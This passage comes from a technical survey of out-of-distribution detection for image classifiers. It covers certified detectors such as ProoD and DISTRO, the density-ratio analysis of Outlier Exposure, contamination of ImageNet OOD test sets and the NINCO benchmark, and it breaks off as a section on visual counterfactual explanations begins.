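ProoD's results are worse at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of real CIFAR-10 images, ProoD accepts 48.0% of unchanged CIFAR-100 images and guarantees that an attacker can get no more than 99.9% accepted. Attacks got 99.7% accepted, so a tighter proof would hardly help. On restricted ImageNet, the rate under attack and the guaranteed upper limit were both 100%. Meinke and colleagues wrote that useful bounds on this rate were beyond all current methods.

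The budgets are also small. The training budget of 0.01 is 2.55 brightness steps, compared with the usual 8 for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the same ProoD networks guarantee an AUROC of 0.392 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.428 for restricted ImageNet against flowers. Meinke and colleagues tested ten discriminator architectures with five to eight layers and found no link between size and guarantee.

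ProoD also does not protect the classifier's answers on real images. To get both kinds of robustness, Meinke and colleagues attached the discriminator to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from RobustBench. Against CIFAR-100, the combined model's AUROC under attack was 0.756, compared with 0.753 for the ResNet-18 alone, and the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.143. The guarantee is probably weak because robust networks tend to be underconfident, so fewer real images score above the proven bounds.

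### Later certificates and defences

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) replaced IBP's confidence bound with randomised smoothing, which works for any architecture. The smoothed classifier averages its probabilities over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. Because of this averaging, the confidence rises by at most $0.80\,r/\sigma$ over an $\ell_2$ distance $r$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the confidence on an OOD image is 10%, the confidence is at most 42% on any image within a distance of 0.1.

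This certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier, and in practice only with high probability, because the user has to estimate the average from many samples. Franco and colleagues call it tighter than GOOD's and ProoD's, but the threat models differ. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.55, at which the bound in the example exceeds 100%.

Their full detector, DISTRO, cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it and keeps a ProoD-style discriminator, so it still depends on IBP and a collection of unrelated images, two dependencies they criticise in ProoD. They report that, averaged across all their detection measures, DISTRO improves on earlier methods by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

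Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, also add noise, but they measure robustness without certifying it. Their detector, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of an image, takes the median and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores agree. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 8/255 that raised the scores of OOD images reduced seven earlier detectors to AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.20, and ROSS to between 0.51 and 0.59, barely better than chance. These attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score without the smoothing, so an attack on the complete detector might do better.

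Other recent certificates cover different failures. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive, and certifies the rate at which they wrongly reject familiar inputs. In its stress test, an attacker moved each outlier's features three quarters of the way towards those of a real input. The false alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) guarantees that a classifier refuses every adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ budget, but the classifier also refuses some unaltered images.

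## What OOD detectors trained on outlier images estimate

Outlier Exposure is one of several ways to train a detector on unrelated images, or outliers. Others add an extra class for the outliers or train a separate network to recognise them. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) asked whether these methods differ in principle or only estimate the same quantity in different ways. They worked out what each method would compute with unlimited data and perfect training, then compared how the resulting scores rank images.

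### The ratio of two densities

The simplest detector is a discriminator like ProoD's, but trained on unchanged images without interval bounds. Let $p(x|i)$ be the density of the training images at $x$, $p(x|o)$ the density of the outliers, and $r$ the ratio $p(x|i)/p(x|o)$. If outliers are $\lambda$ times as common as familiar images, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ belongs to the task:

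$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i) + \lambda\,p(x|o)} = \frac{r}{r + \lambda}$$

An ideal discriminator trained with cross-entropy outputs the probability that an image $x$ comes from the task. Suppose 80% of images like $x$ come from the task. If the discriminator outputs $d$ for them, its average loss is $-0.8\log d - 0.2\log(1-d)$, which is smallest at $d = 0.8$.

An image with a ratio of 4 has a probability of 4/5 = 0.8 when both kinds of image are equally common and 4/13 ≈ 0.31 when outliers are nine times as common. For an image with a ratio of 2, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.18. The first image ranks above the second either way, because $r/(r+\lambda)$ always rises with $r$. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would accept both images when the two kinds are equally common and reject both when outliers are nine times as common.

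Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they give the same AUROC for every pair of in-distribution and outlier data. They prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that the two scores then have the same false positive rates too. The discriminator's output is therefore equivalent to the density ratio, which statisticians already used to find outliers, as *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) describes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022), from the same month as the Tübingen paper, also proposes estimating the ratio with a binary classifier instead of two complex generative models.

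### Density models and energy scores

Some detectors use no outliers and only model the density of the training images. Uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere in the pixel range, so with noise as the outliers, the ratio equals $p(x|i)$. An ideal density model therefore ranks images exactly as an ideal discriminator between training images and noise would. Learning to recognise noise did not help CEDA detect CIFAR-100 photographs, and the same weakness helps explain why density models are so bad at detecting unfamiliar photographs.

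In the group's CIFAR-10 experiment, the image model PixelCNN++ and a discriminator trained against noise both detected noise perfectly. Over seven other test sets, the average AUROC was 0.57 for PixelCNN++ and 0.46 for the discriminator. On house numbers, they reached 0.07 and 0.71. Two methods with equivalent ideal scores can therefore behave very differently after training.

Energy-based detection, a method from 2020, computes the energy $E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ from the logits. Training pushes the energy below a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ on familiar images and above a higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$ on outliers. A constant added to every logit changes only the energy, so an ideal network can satisfy this goal without becoming a worse classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its negative energy is

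$$-E(x) = p(i|x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

With margins of −10 and −4, this is $6\,p(i|x) + 4$, which rises with $p(i|x)$. The energy score is therefore equivalent to the discriminator's output, even though the two are trained with very different losses.

### The three scores

A background-class detector trains an extra class, $K+1$, on the outliers. In the ideal case, the extra class receives the probability $1 - p(i|x)$, and each ordinary class $k$ receives $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)$, where $p(k|x,i)$ is the probability of class $k$ if the image belongs to the task. The user can score an image by one minus the extra class's probability, or by the largest probability among the ordinary classes:

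$$s_1 = p(i|x), \qquad s_2 = p(i|x)\,\max_k p(k|x,i)$$

Outlier Exposure has no extra class. Among images like $x$, a share $p(i|x)$ comes with ordinary labels and the rest with a uniform target. The ideal network outputs the average of these targets, $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + (1-p(i|x))/K$ for each class, so its confidence is

$$s_3 = p(i|x)\left[\max_k p(k|x,i) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

CCU and ProoD build this same mixture into the model with an explicit density model or discriminator, while Outlier Exposure learns it implicitly.

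The score $s_1$ depends only on the density ratio. Both $s_2$ and $s_3$ also use the classifier's certainty about the class, and $s_3$ gives it more weight. With ten classes, the three scores can rank the same three images in three different orders:

| Image | $p(i\|x)$ | Largest class probability | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
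| C | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The discriminator's score ranks image B first, although the classifier has very low confidence in any class for B. Image C is probably an outlier, but $s_3$ ranks it above B because the classifier has high confidence in one class for C.

When a score uses class information, the assumed frequency of outliers also affects how it ranks images. Suppose one image has a density ratio of 4 and a largest class probability of 0.6, and another has a ratio of 1 and a largest class probability of 1. If outliers are as common as in-distribution images, $s_2$ is 0.48 for the first and 0.50 for the second. If outliers are nine times as common, $s_2$ is 0.18 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so the order reverses.

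Class information can also hide a clear difference between in-distribution and outlier images. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that predicts the issuing country of one-euro coins, trained with poker chips as outliers. The common side of the coin looks the same for every country, so with 20 countries the ideal classifier gives each one 5% when shown that side. Outlier Exposure trains it to give each country 5% for poker chips too. A discriminator would easily separate coins from chips, and so would $s_2$, which is about 5% for the common side and close to zero for the chip.

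### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The group trained the methods on the same architecture, using about 8.9 million photographs from OpenImages as outliers. All followed the same schedule except the energy detector, which started from a trained classifier and trained for ten more epochs. In the group's own combined model, the classifier and the discriminator share every layer except the last. The table gives AUROCs, and the averages cover seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, none used in training.

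| Method | Score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | confidence | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.821 | 0.761 |
| Outlier Exposure | $s_3$ | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.760 |
| Energy | $s_1$ | 0.932 | 0.769 | 0.887 | 0.711 |
| Background class | $s_1$ | 0.950 | 0.796 | 0.884 | 0.605 |
| Background class | $s_2$ | 0.972 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.749 |
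| Shared discriminator | $s_1$ | 0.925 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.478 |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | $s_2$ | 0.973 | 0.897 | 0.907 | 0.755 |

For the background class and the combined model, $s_3$ gave almost identical results to $s_2$. Every method that used class information did about as well as Outlier Exposure, which supports the theory. The differences among these methods are too small to show which is best. Over five training runs on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure and the combined model both averaged 0.972.

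Training on outliers barely helped in the hardest comparison, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 0.896 and Outlier Exposure reached 0.900. Most of the gain came from images that differ more from CIFAR-10, such as celebrity faces, where the AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.999.

The discriminator's score looks better when errors are counted at a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-100, the background class had an average false positive rate of 31.1% with $s_1$ and 33.3% with $s_2$, compared with 35.0% for Outlier Exposure. With $s_1$ it accepted far fewer house numbers than with $s_2$ (11.6% against 37.1%) but more CIFAR-10 images (93.9% against 84.5%). The ranking therefore depends on the mixture of test sets as well as on the measure.

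### The effect of sharing features

A discriminator trained as a separate network did worse than the shared one. On CIFAR-10 its average AUROC was 0.890 rather than 0.925, and against CIFAR-100 images it was 0.586 rather than 0.683. Combining the separate discriminator with a separate classifier gave 0.964 on CIFAR-10 and 0.890 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.973 and 0.907 for the shared model.

With shared features, the classifier's confidence alone also detected outliers better on CIFAR-10, averaging 0.955 instead of 0.919, although the classifier's own loss never involved an outlier. There was no such gain on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, an ordinary classifier paired with the shared discriminator detected outliers as well as the full shared model. The discriminator therefore seems to be the part that benefits from shared features, probably because learning the classes helps it learn what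 the familiar images contain.

A discriminator needs no class labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled familiar images. Using labels for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the discriminator on all the images and the classifier on the labelled ones. Accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.5% for Outlier Exposure trained on the labelled tenth. The discriminator's average false positive rate was 28.4%, compared with 86.4% for Outlier Exposure.

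### Dependence on the outlier set

The ideal score $s_1$ is the best possible detector for the outliers used in training. The shared discriminator wrongly accepted 0.04% of new OpenImages photographs, while Outlier Exposure accepted 3.5%. On other images $s_1$ may be useless, since the ratio compares the training images with one particular set of outliers. The group repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with three outlier sets, and the table shows the AUROC against CIFAR-100 images.

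| Outliers used in training | Discriminator alone ($s_1$) | With the classifier ($s_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| OpenImages | 0.683 | 0.897 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.552 | 0.885 |

Tiny Images, the dataset CIFAR-10 was drawn from, works best because its images differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in what they show. The OpenImages run also used stronger data augmentation, but that hardly explains such a large gap. After training on house numbers, the discriminator recognised them perfectly, yet it ranked uniform noise above a CIFAR-10 photograph in 61% of pairs.

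Small technical differences can also spoil the outlier set. When the researchers shrank the outlier images with a different interpolation method from the one used for the CIFAR images, the discriminator learned to recognise the method. It reached 100% accuracy in training but did not generalise to the test sets.

For an unforeseen input, which resembles neither collection, both densities may be practically zero. The theory avoids this by assuming that the outliers cover the whole pixel range, but no real collection does, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates. Class information provides a fallback, because an image gets a high $s_2$ only if the discriminator rates it as in-distribution and the classifier clearly assigns it to one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend $s_2$, with a background class or the shared model, when it is unknown what inputs the detector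 will receive. Class information doesn't help when the classifier is itself overconfident.

### Detectors that need no outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues found that what a network learns from one outlier set carries over to others, but later papers emphasise the exceptions more. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that training outliers rarely represent everything a detector will meet in use, and *GAFD-CC* (2025) adds that training on them can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier it has seen. Both problems follow directly from the density ratio that these detectors estimate.

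Many users prefer post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a network that is already trained. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) compared 28 such scores in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. No score was best on every dataset, and combining scores that capture different information gave better results. *BootOOD* (2025) trains on artificial outliers made from the network's own features, because even a carefully chosen outlier set may miss the fine distinctions between similar classes.

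A detector trained without outliers still needs an assumption about them. A post-hoc score ranks inputs, and by Bayes' rule the best ranking depends on which unfamiliar inputs appear. A detector that uses a distance in feature space replaces the unknown outlier density with the assumption that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training data.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this guess often fails. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs. Distance in feature space gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Confidence fails because it measures doubt about which class is right, and an ImageNet photograph with several objects is ambiguous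 but familiar. When such photographs were the familiar images, confidence distinguished them from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet images, this classifier's error (one minus the AUROC) stayed above 5% on unfamiliar classes similar to ImageNet's. This error, which they call irreducible, is a limit only for detectors that keep those features. Training with outliers can change the features, as the shared discriminator shows.

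They found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their test sets, though not on handwritten digits. It also lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on shifted versions of its own classes, such as corrupted images, so better detection may come with worse answers on familiar objects in unusual conditions. To test the extra class, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The extra class caught bottles and cans but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

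The two groups agree on the mathematics. Li and colleagues also write the correct score as a ratio of densities and reject the density of the training images as a substitute. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones follow one centred at 2. A model centred at 0 describes the familiar inputs perfectly, but it gives inputs at −1 and 1 the same score. A model centred far to the left describes the familiar inputs very poorly but is an ideal detector, because its density falls steadily from left to right, as the true ratio does.

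The dispute is about whether training outliers can stand in for future ones. The Tübingen results show they often can for broad differences, such as photographs against faces or noise, but much less well for closely related classes. Li and colleagues are right that no score can fix this without information about the unfamiliar inputs. But "wrong question" is too strong a criticism of Outlier Exposure, because its ideal score contains the right ratio for its training outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease recognition, accordingly treats an explicit outlier class as a kind of upper limit on performance, available only to someone who already has labelled examples of the outliers.

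Some of the apparent failures come from errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts part of Li and colleagues' criticism but describes a benchmark whose outlier set included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found similar errors in the ImageNet test sets they examined.

Other recent papers question how people interpret the scores. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats the usual benchmark as a binary classification task whose ideal score is the density ratio, so a good AUROC is weak evidence that a score measures a model's uncertainty. According to *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026), detectors depend on a finite sample of familiar images, and a different sample would change the scores of some inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*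 (2025) found that scores from CIFAR-10 detectors overlap heavily across different kinds of unfamiliar input even when the AUROC is high. A user may therefore be able to tell from a low score that an image is unusual, but not whether it shows a new object or an altered familiar one.

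## NINCO and the errors in ImageNet OOD test sets

AUROCs and false positive rates for OOD detection are reliable only if the outliers in the test set really are outliers. This was often untrue of the test sets used for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected samples of the popular test sets by hand and found that in three of the sets, more than half of the supposed outliers showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes.

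### Testing a detector on ImageNet

The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ImageNet's validation images, then measures the false positive rate, which is the share of outlier images the detector also accepts. This rate is meaningful only if no outlier image contains an ImageNet object, even in the background.

That condition is hard to meet because the 1,000 classes include many everyday things, such as plates, poles, mushrooms and seashores. Researchers build most test sets by taking a larger collection and picking classes whose names are not among the 1,000. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this lets ImageNet classes into the test sets in two ways. Some of the chosen classes overlap in meaning with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other classes don't overlap, but some of their images show an ImageNet object, such as a plane in a photograph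 of the sky or a zebra among pictures of striped textures.

The researchers checked 400 random images from each set and left out the unclear ones, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. With samples of this size, the shares below could be off by up to about five percentage points.

| Test set | Where the images come from | Share showing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Photographs of scenes | 59.5% |
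| Species | iNaturalist, a site for wildlife photographs | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K, the larger parent of ImageNet-1K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | Classes dropped from an earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Images of 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
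| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

The test sets drawn from ImageNet-21K contain many errors, partly because its class hierarchy is missing links. For example, "police dog" is not linked to any other dog class, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class. In the Species dataset, the largest group, fungi, largely overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom" class.

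### The effect on the measured false positive rate

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 200 contain ImageNet objects. The detector accepts 25% of the 800 true outliers, or 200 images. It also accepts 95% of the contaminated images, as it should, which adds 190. The measured false positive rate is 39% instead of 25%. In general, if $c$ is the contaminated share, $f$ the share of true outliers accepted and $a$ the share of contaminated images accepted,

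$$\text{measured rate} = (1-c)\,f + c\,a$$

A perfect detector, with $f = 0$, would still score 19% on this set and about 57% on Places. Contamination also makes improvements look smaller, since a detector that accepts half as many true outliers would score 29%, which looks like an improvement of only a quarter.

Worse, the error can favour the weaker network. Suppose another classifier also accepts 25% of the true outliers but recognises only half of the contaminated images, perhaps because the objects are small or partly hidden. Its measured false positive rate is 30%, which looks better than 39%. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a real case, a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer (ViT) confidently recognised the pole, which counted as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, so its low confidence counted as a success.

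Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the ViT's false positive rate by 25.6 points with confidence as the score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class. On Places, the rates fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, improved more on both datasets, so the contaminated sets had understated its lead. On Species, over 85% of one strong detector's "false positives" contained ImageNet objects.

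### How the group built NINCO

The group's replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species and seven from a collection of food photographs. The rest come from other image collections and the web, and include scissors, shuttlecocks and fire extinguishers. The group chose varied and difficult classes because nobody can draw a random sample of every kind of image a classifier might be given.

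They first checked each class against dictionary definitions, Wikipedia and the iNaturalist taxonomy. ImageNet describes each of its classes with one or more keywords, and they rejected any candidate that fitted one of them. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is a keyword, even though the scientific name in the same list refers only to the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it is not a sea lion.

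Then they inspected every image themselves instead of paying outside labellers. Each image appeared with a ViT's five most likely classes as a reminder of what to look for. They removed an image if any ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if it did not show the intended object, as with photographs of animal tracks. The reminder might have drawn their attention away from objects the ViT had missed, but 1,000 classes are probably too many to keep in mind without one.

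NINCO's main measure is the average of the false positive rates for its 64 classes, so a class with 31 images counts as much as one with 176. The group also published the 2,715 clean images from its samples of eleven older test sets, and recommended that anyone who reports results on the original sets also report results on these images.

### Which detectors and networks did best

The group tested 26 ImageNet classifiers with eleven detection methods each. It also tested two CLIP networks, which learn from captioned images and can classify without ImageNet training. Four of the methods that use the features of the network's last hidden layer matter most here:

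- Mahalanobis fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with the same shape for all classes, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest class centre.
- Relative Mahalanobis also fits a single Gaussian to all the training images and subtracts the distance to it. If an image is 50 from its nearest class and 60 from the single Gaussian, its score is 10. An image at 40 and 35 scores −5 and ranks lower, although it is closer to a class.
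- ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training features vary, and adds this amount as an extra logit.
- Relative cosine compares the angles between the image's features and the class averages, then applies the softmax.

The table gives the average false positive rate on NINCO, in percent. "Pretrained" networks were first trained on ImageNet-21K or, in the last row, on a collection of 300 million images.

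| Network | Accuracy | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained | 86.0 | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 45.0 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 86.3 | 47.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 72.4 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 |
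| EfficientNet-B7, pretrained | 86.8 | 63.2 | 87.4 | 68.7 | 89.2 | 63.7 |

The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance was the best combination, but this distance did worse than plain confidence on 11 of the 26 classifiers. Relative Mahalanobis beat plain confidence on 22 of the 26, and relative cosine did so on 23. These two methods are therefore better starting points for a user who cannot test many combinations.

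Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made the classifiers more accurate, which helped confidence-based detection, and it also seems to have produced features that suit the distance-based methods. These networks may have seen NINCO's classes during pretraining, but the group found no substantial difference in the benefit between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that do not. Larger pretraining collections did not guarantee better detection, as the EfficientNet's results show, and the better of the two CLIP networks still accepted 67.1% of the outliers.

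Results vary widely between classes. The best pair accepted none of the images of one wallflower species but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K images labeled 92% of the seals as fur seals, so it is possible to tell them apart from sea lions.

The rankings on NINCO differ from those on the older sets. For the pretrained ViT, ViM was the best method on the older sets, but on NINCO the Mahalanobis distance ranked first and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. With confidence as the score, CLIP-pretrained ViTs were the best networks on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt did better on NINCO.

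Contamination explains only part of this. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, ViM and Mahalanobis tied at 22.4% for the ViT, and a CLIP-pretrained network using confidence as its score still came first. The choice of outlier classes probably explains the rest, as one would expect if the ideal score is a density ratio that depends on the outliers.

### The unit tests

The group also assembled 17 simple kinds of synthetic image that any detector should reject, with 400 examples of each. They include plain black, white and grey images, coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, and photographs with shuffled pixels. A broken or covered camera could send a black or white image to a real system. A detector fails on a kind of image if it accepts more than 10% of the examples. The group reports the number of failures separately, because a serious failure on black images would barely change an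 average that included 64 other classes.

Many pairs of network and detector failed. The table shows false positive rates for two pretrained networks, in percent.

| Network and score | Black | White | Shades of grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-B, ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, confidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
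| ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM were often the best methods on photographs, but each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. The two cosine scores failed several tests on only seven. The pretrained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination on NINCO, passed all 17 tests.

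### ImageNet-OOD and changes of style

NINCO's photographs come mostly from outside ImageNet, so they may also differ from ImageNet's in style, framing or quality. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, objected that a detector could use such differences without recognising that the object is new. Their test set, also called ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's.

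To avoid overlaps, Yang and colleagues removed every ImageNet-1K class and every class above or below it in the hierarchy. They also removed all living things because the hierarchy is unreliable for them. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish by eye, which ruled out "viola" because it looks too much like ImageNet's "violin". They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images.

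Checking ImageNet-OOD's 31,807 images took six hours, which is less than a second per image for one person, so NINCO's check of individual images was probably stricter. Most of NINCO's classes are living things, while ImageNet-OOD has no classes of living things.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for five of the detectors. In the last column, the familiar images are sketches of ImageNet-1K objects, which a detector of new classes should accept.

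| Detector | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B (simplifies the features) | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

ViM and ASH-B beat confidence by 4.3 and 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but both gains disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat confidence by more than 0.9 points. The last column suggests that the detectors had responded to changes in image style. ViM rated a sketch of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one in 68% of pairs.

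Yang and colleagues found that zooming in on an image could be enough to lower its score from the detector ViM. A ResNet-50 correctly classified an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers enlarged the ostrich, the network was still 98% confident, but ViM rated the image as more familiar than only 61.6% of the outliers. They also ran the detectors on untrained networks, for which no image is familiar, so the AUROC should be 0.5. The detectors still flagged blurred images as outliers and accepted noisy ones.

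The largest logit separates ImageNet images from outliers slightly better than confidence does, but this gain has little practical value if the purpose is to catch mistakes. It came from misclassified ImageNet images, which the largest logit ranked further above the outliers (an AUROC of 61.8% instead of 54.7%). For correctly classified images, the AUROC fell slightly, from 86.9% to 86.3%.

Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, so their results do not contradict the large gains on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that ViM and Mahalanobis did worse than confidence on a ResNet-50. The largest gains on NINCO came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the pessimistic conclusion about modern detectors may not extend to those networks.

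### Test sets in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have adopted NINCO but still use the contaminated sets. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, test on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, but also on ImageNet-O. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes NINCO as free of ImageNet classes and uses it alongside SSB-hard and Textures.

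The same mixture appears in OpenOOD, a common benchmark that averages results over five sets. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives these false positive rates, in percent, for Swin-T, a small transformer. VNS is the paper's own method, and GEN is a score computed from the class probabilities.

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
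|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80.9 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 60.9 | 49.3 | 57.9 |
| GEN | 79.2 | 48.0 | 20.5 | 44.6 | 32.7 | 45.0 |
| VNS | 70.0 | 41.9 | 15.2 | 42.9 | 25.7 | 39.2 |

SSB-hard makes up a fifth of that average. If 41.6% of its images show ImageNet objects and a detector accepts 95% of those, they add about 40 points to the rate. VNS would then accept about 52% of the true outliers in SSB-hard and confidence about 71%, a difference of 19 points instead of 11. The 95% is a rough assumption, since detectors probably miss some of the less visible objects.

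*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026) measures the effect with current detectors by comparing the full older test sets with the Tübingen group's cleaned samples. The table gives the lowest false positive rate of any detector.

| Test set | Full set | Cleaned sample | Images in the cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% | 309 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% | 235 |

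The effect is smallest for the set with the least contamination. On ImageNet-1K-OOD, the best AUROC rose from 83.3% to 91.3%, and the best method changed from GEN to Maha++, a variant of the Mahalanobis method. The cleaned samples are small, so a single image changes the last rate by 0.4 points.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, average false positive rates range from 16.9% to 59.4% on NINCO and from 18.8% to 64.1% on ImageNet-OOD. The lowest NINCO rate is well below the 27.5% reported in 2023, though the two figures may average over classes differently. The new benchmark uses 655 images from ImageNet-1K's validation set as outliers, and even the best detector accepted 65.0% of them.

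## Visual counterfactual explanations from robust classifiers

Robust accuracy and false positive rates measure how often a classifier fails, while a visual counterfactual explanation can help show which parts of an image its predictions depend on. Suppose a classifier finds signs of a disease in an X-ray. The counterfactual is a second X-ray, as similar as possible to the first, that the classifier labels healthy. A developer can compare the two and judge whether the difference has anything to do with the disease.

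Hein's group searches for the image within a budget $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$ that has the highest probability for a chosen target class $t$:

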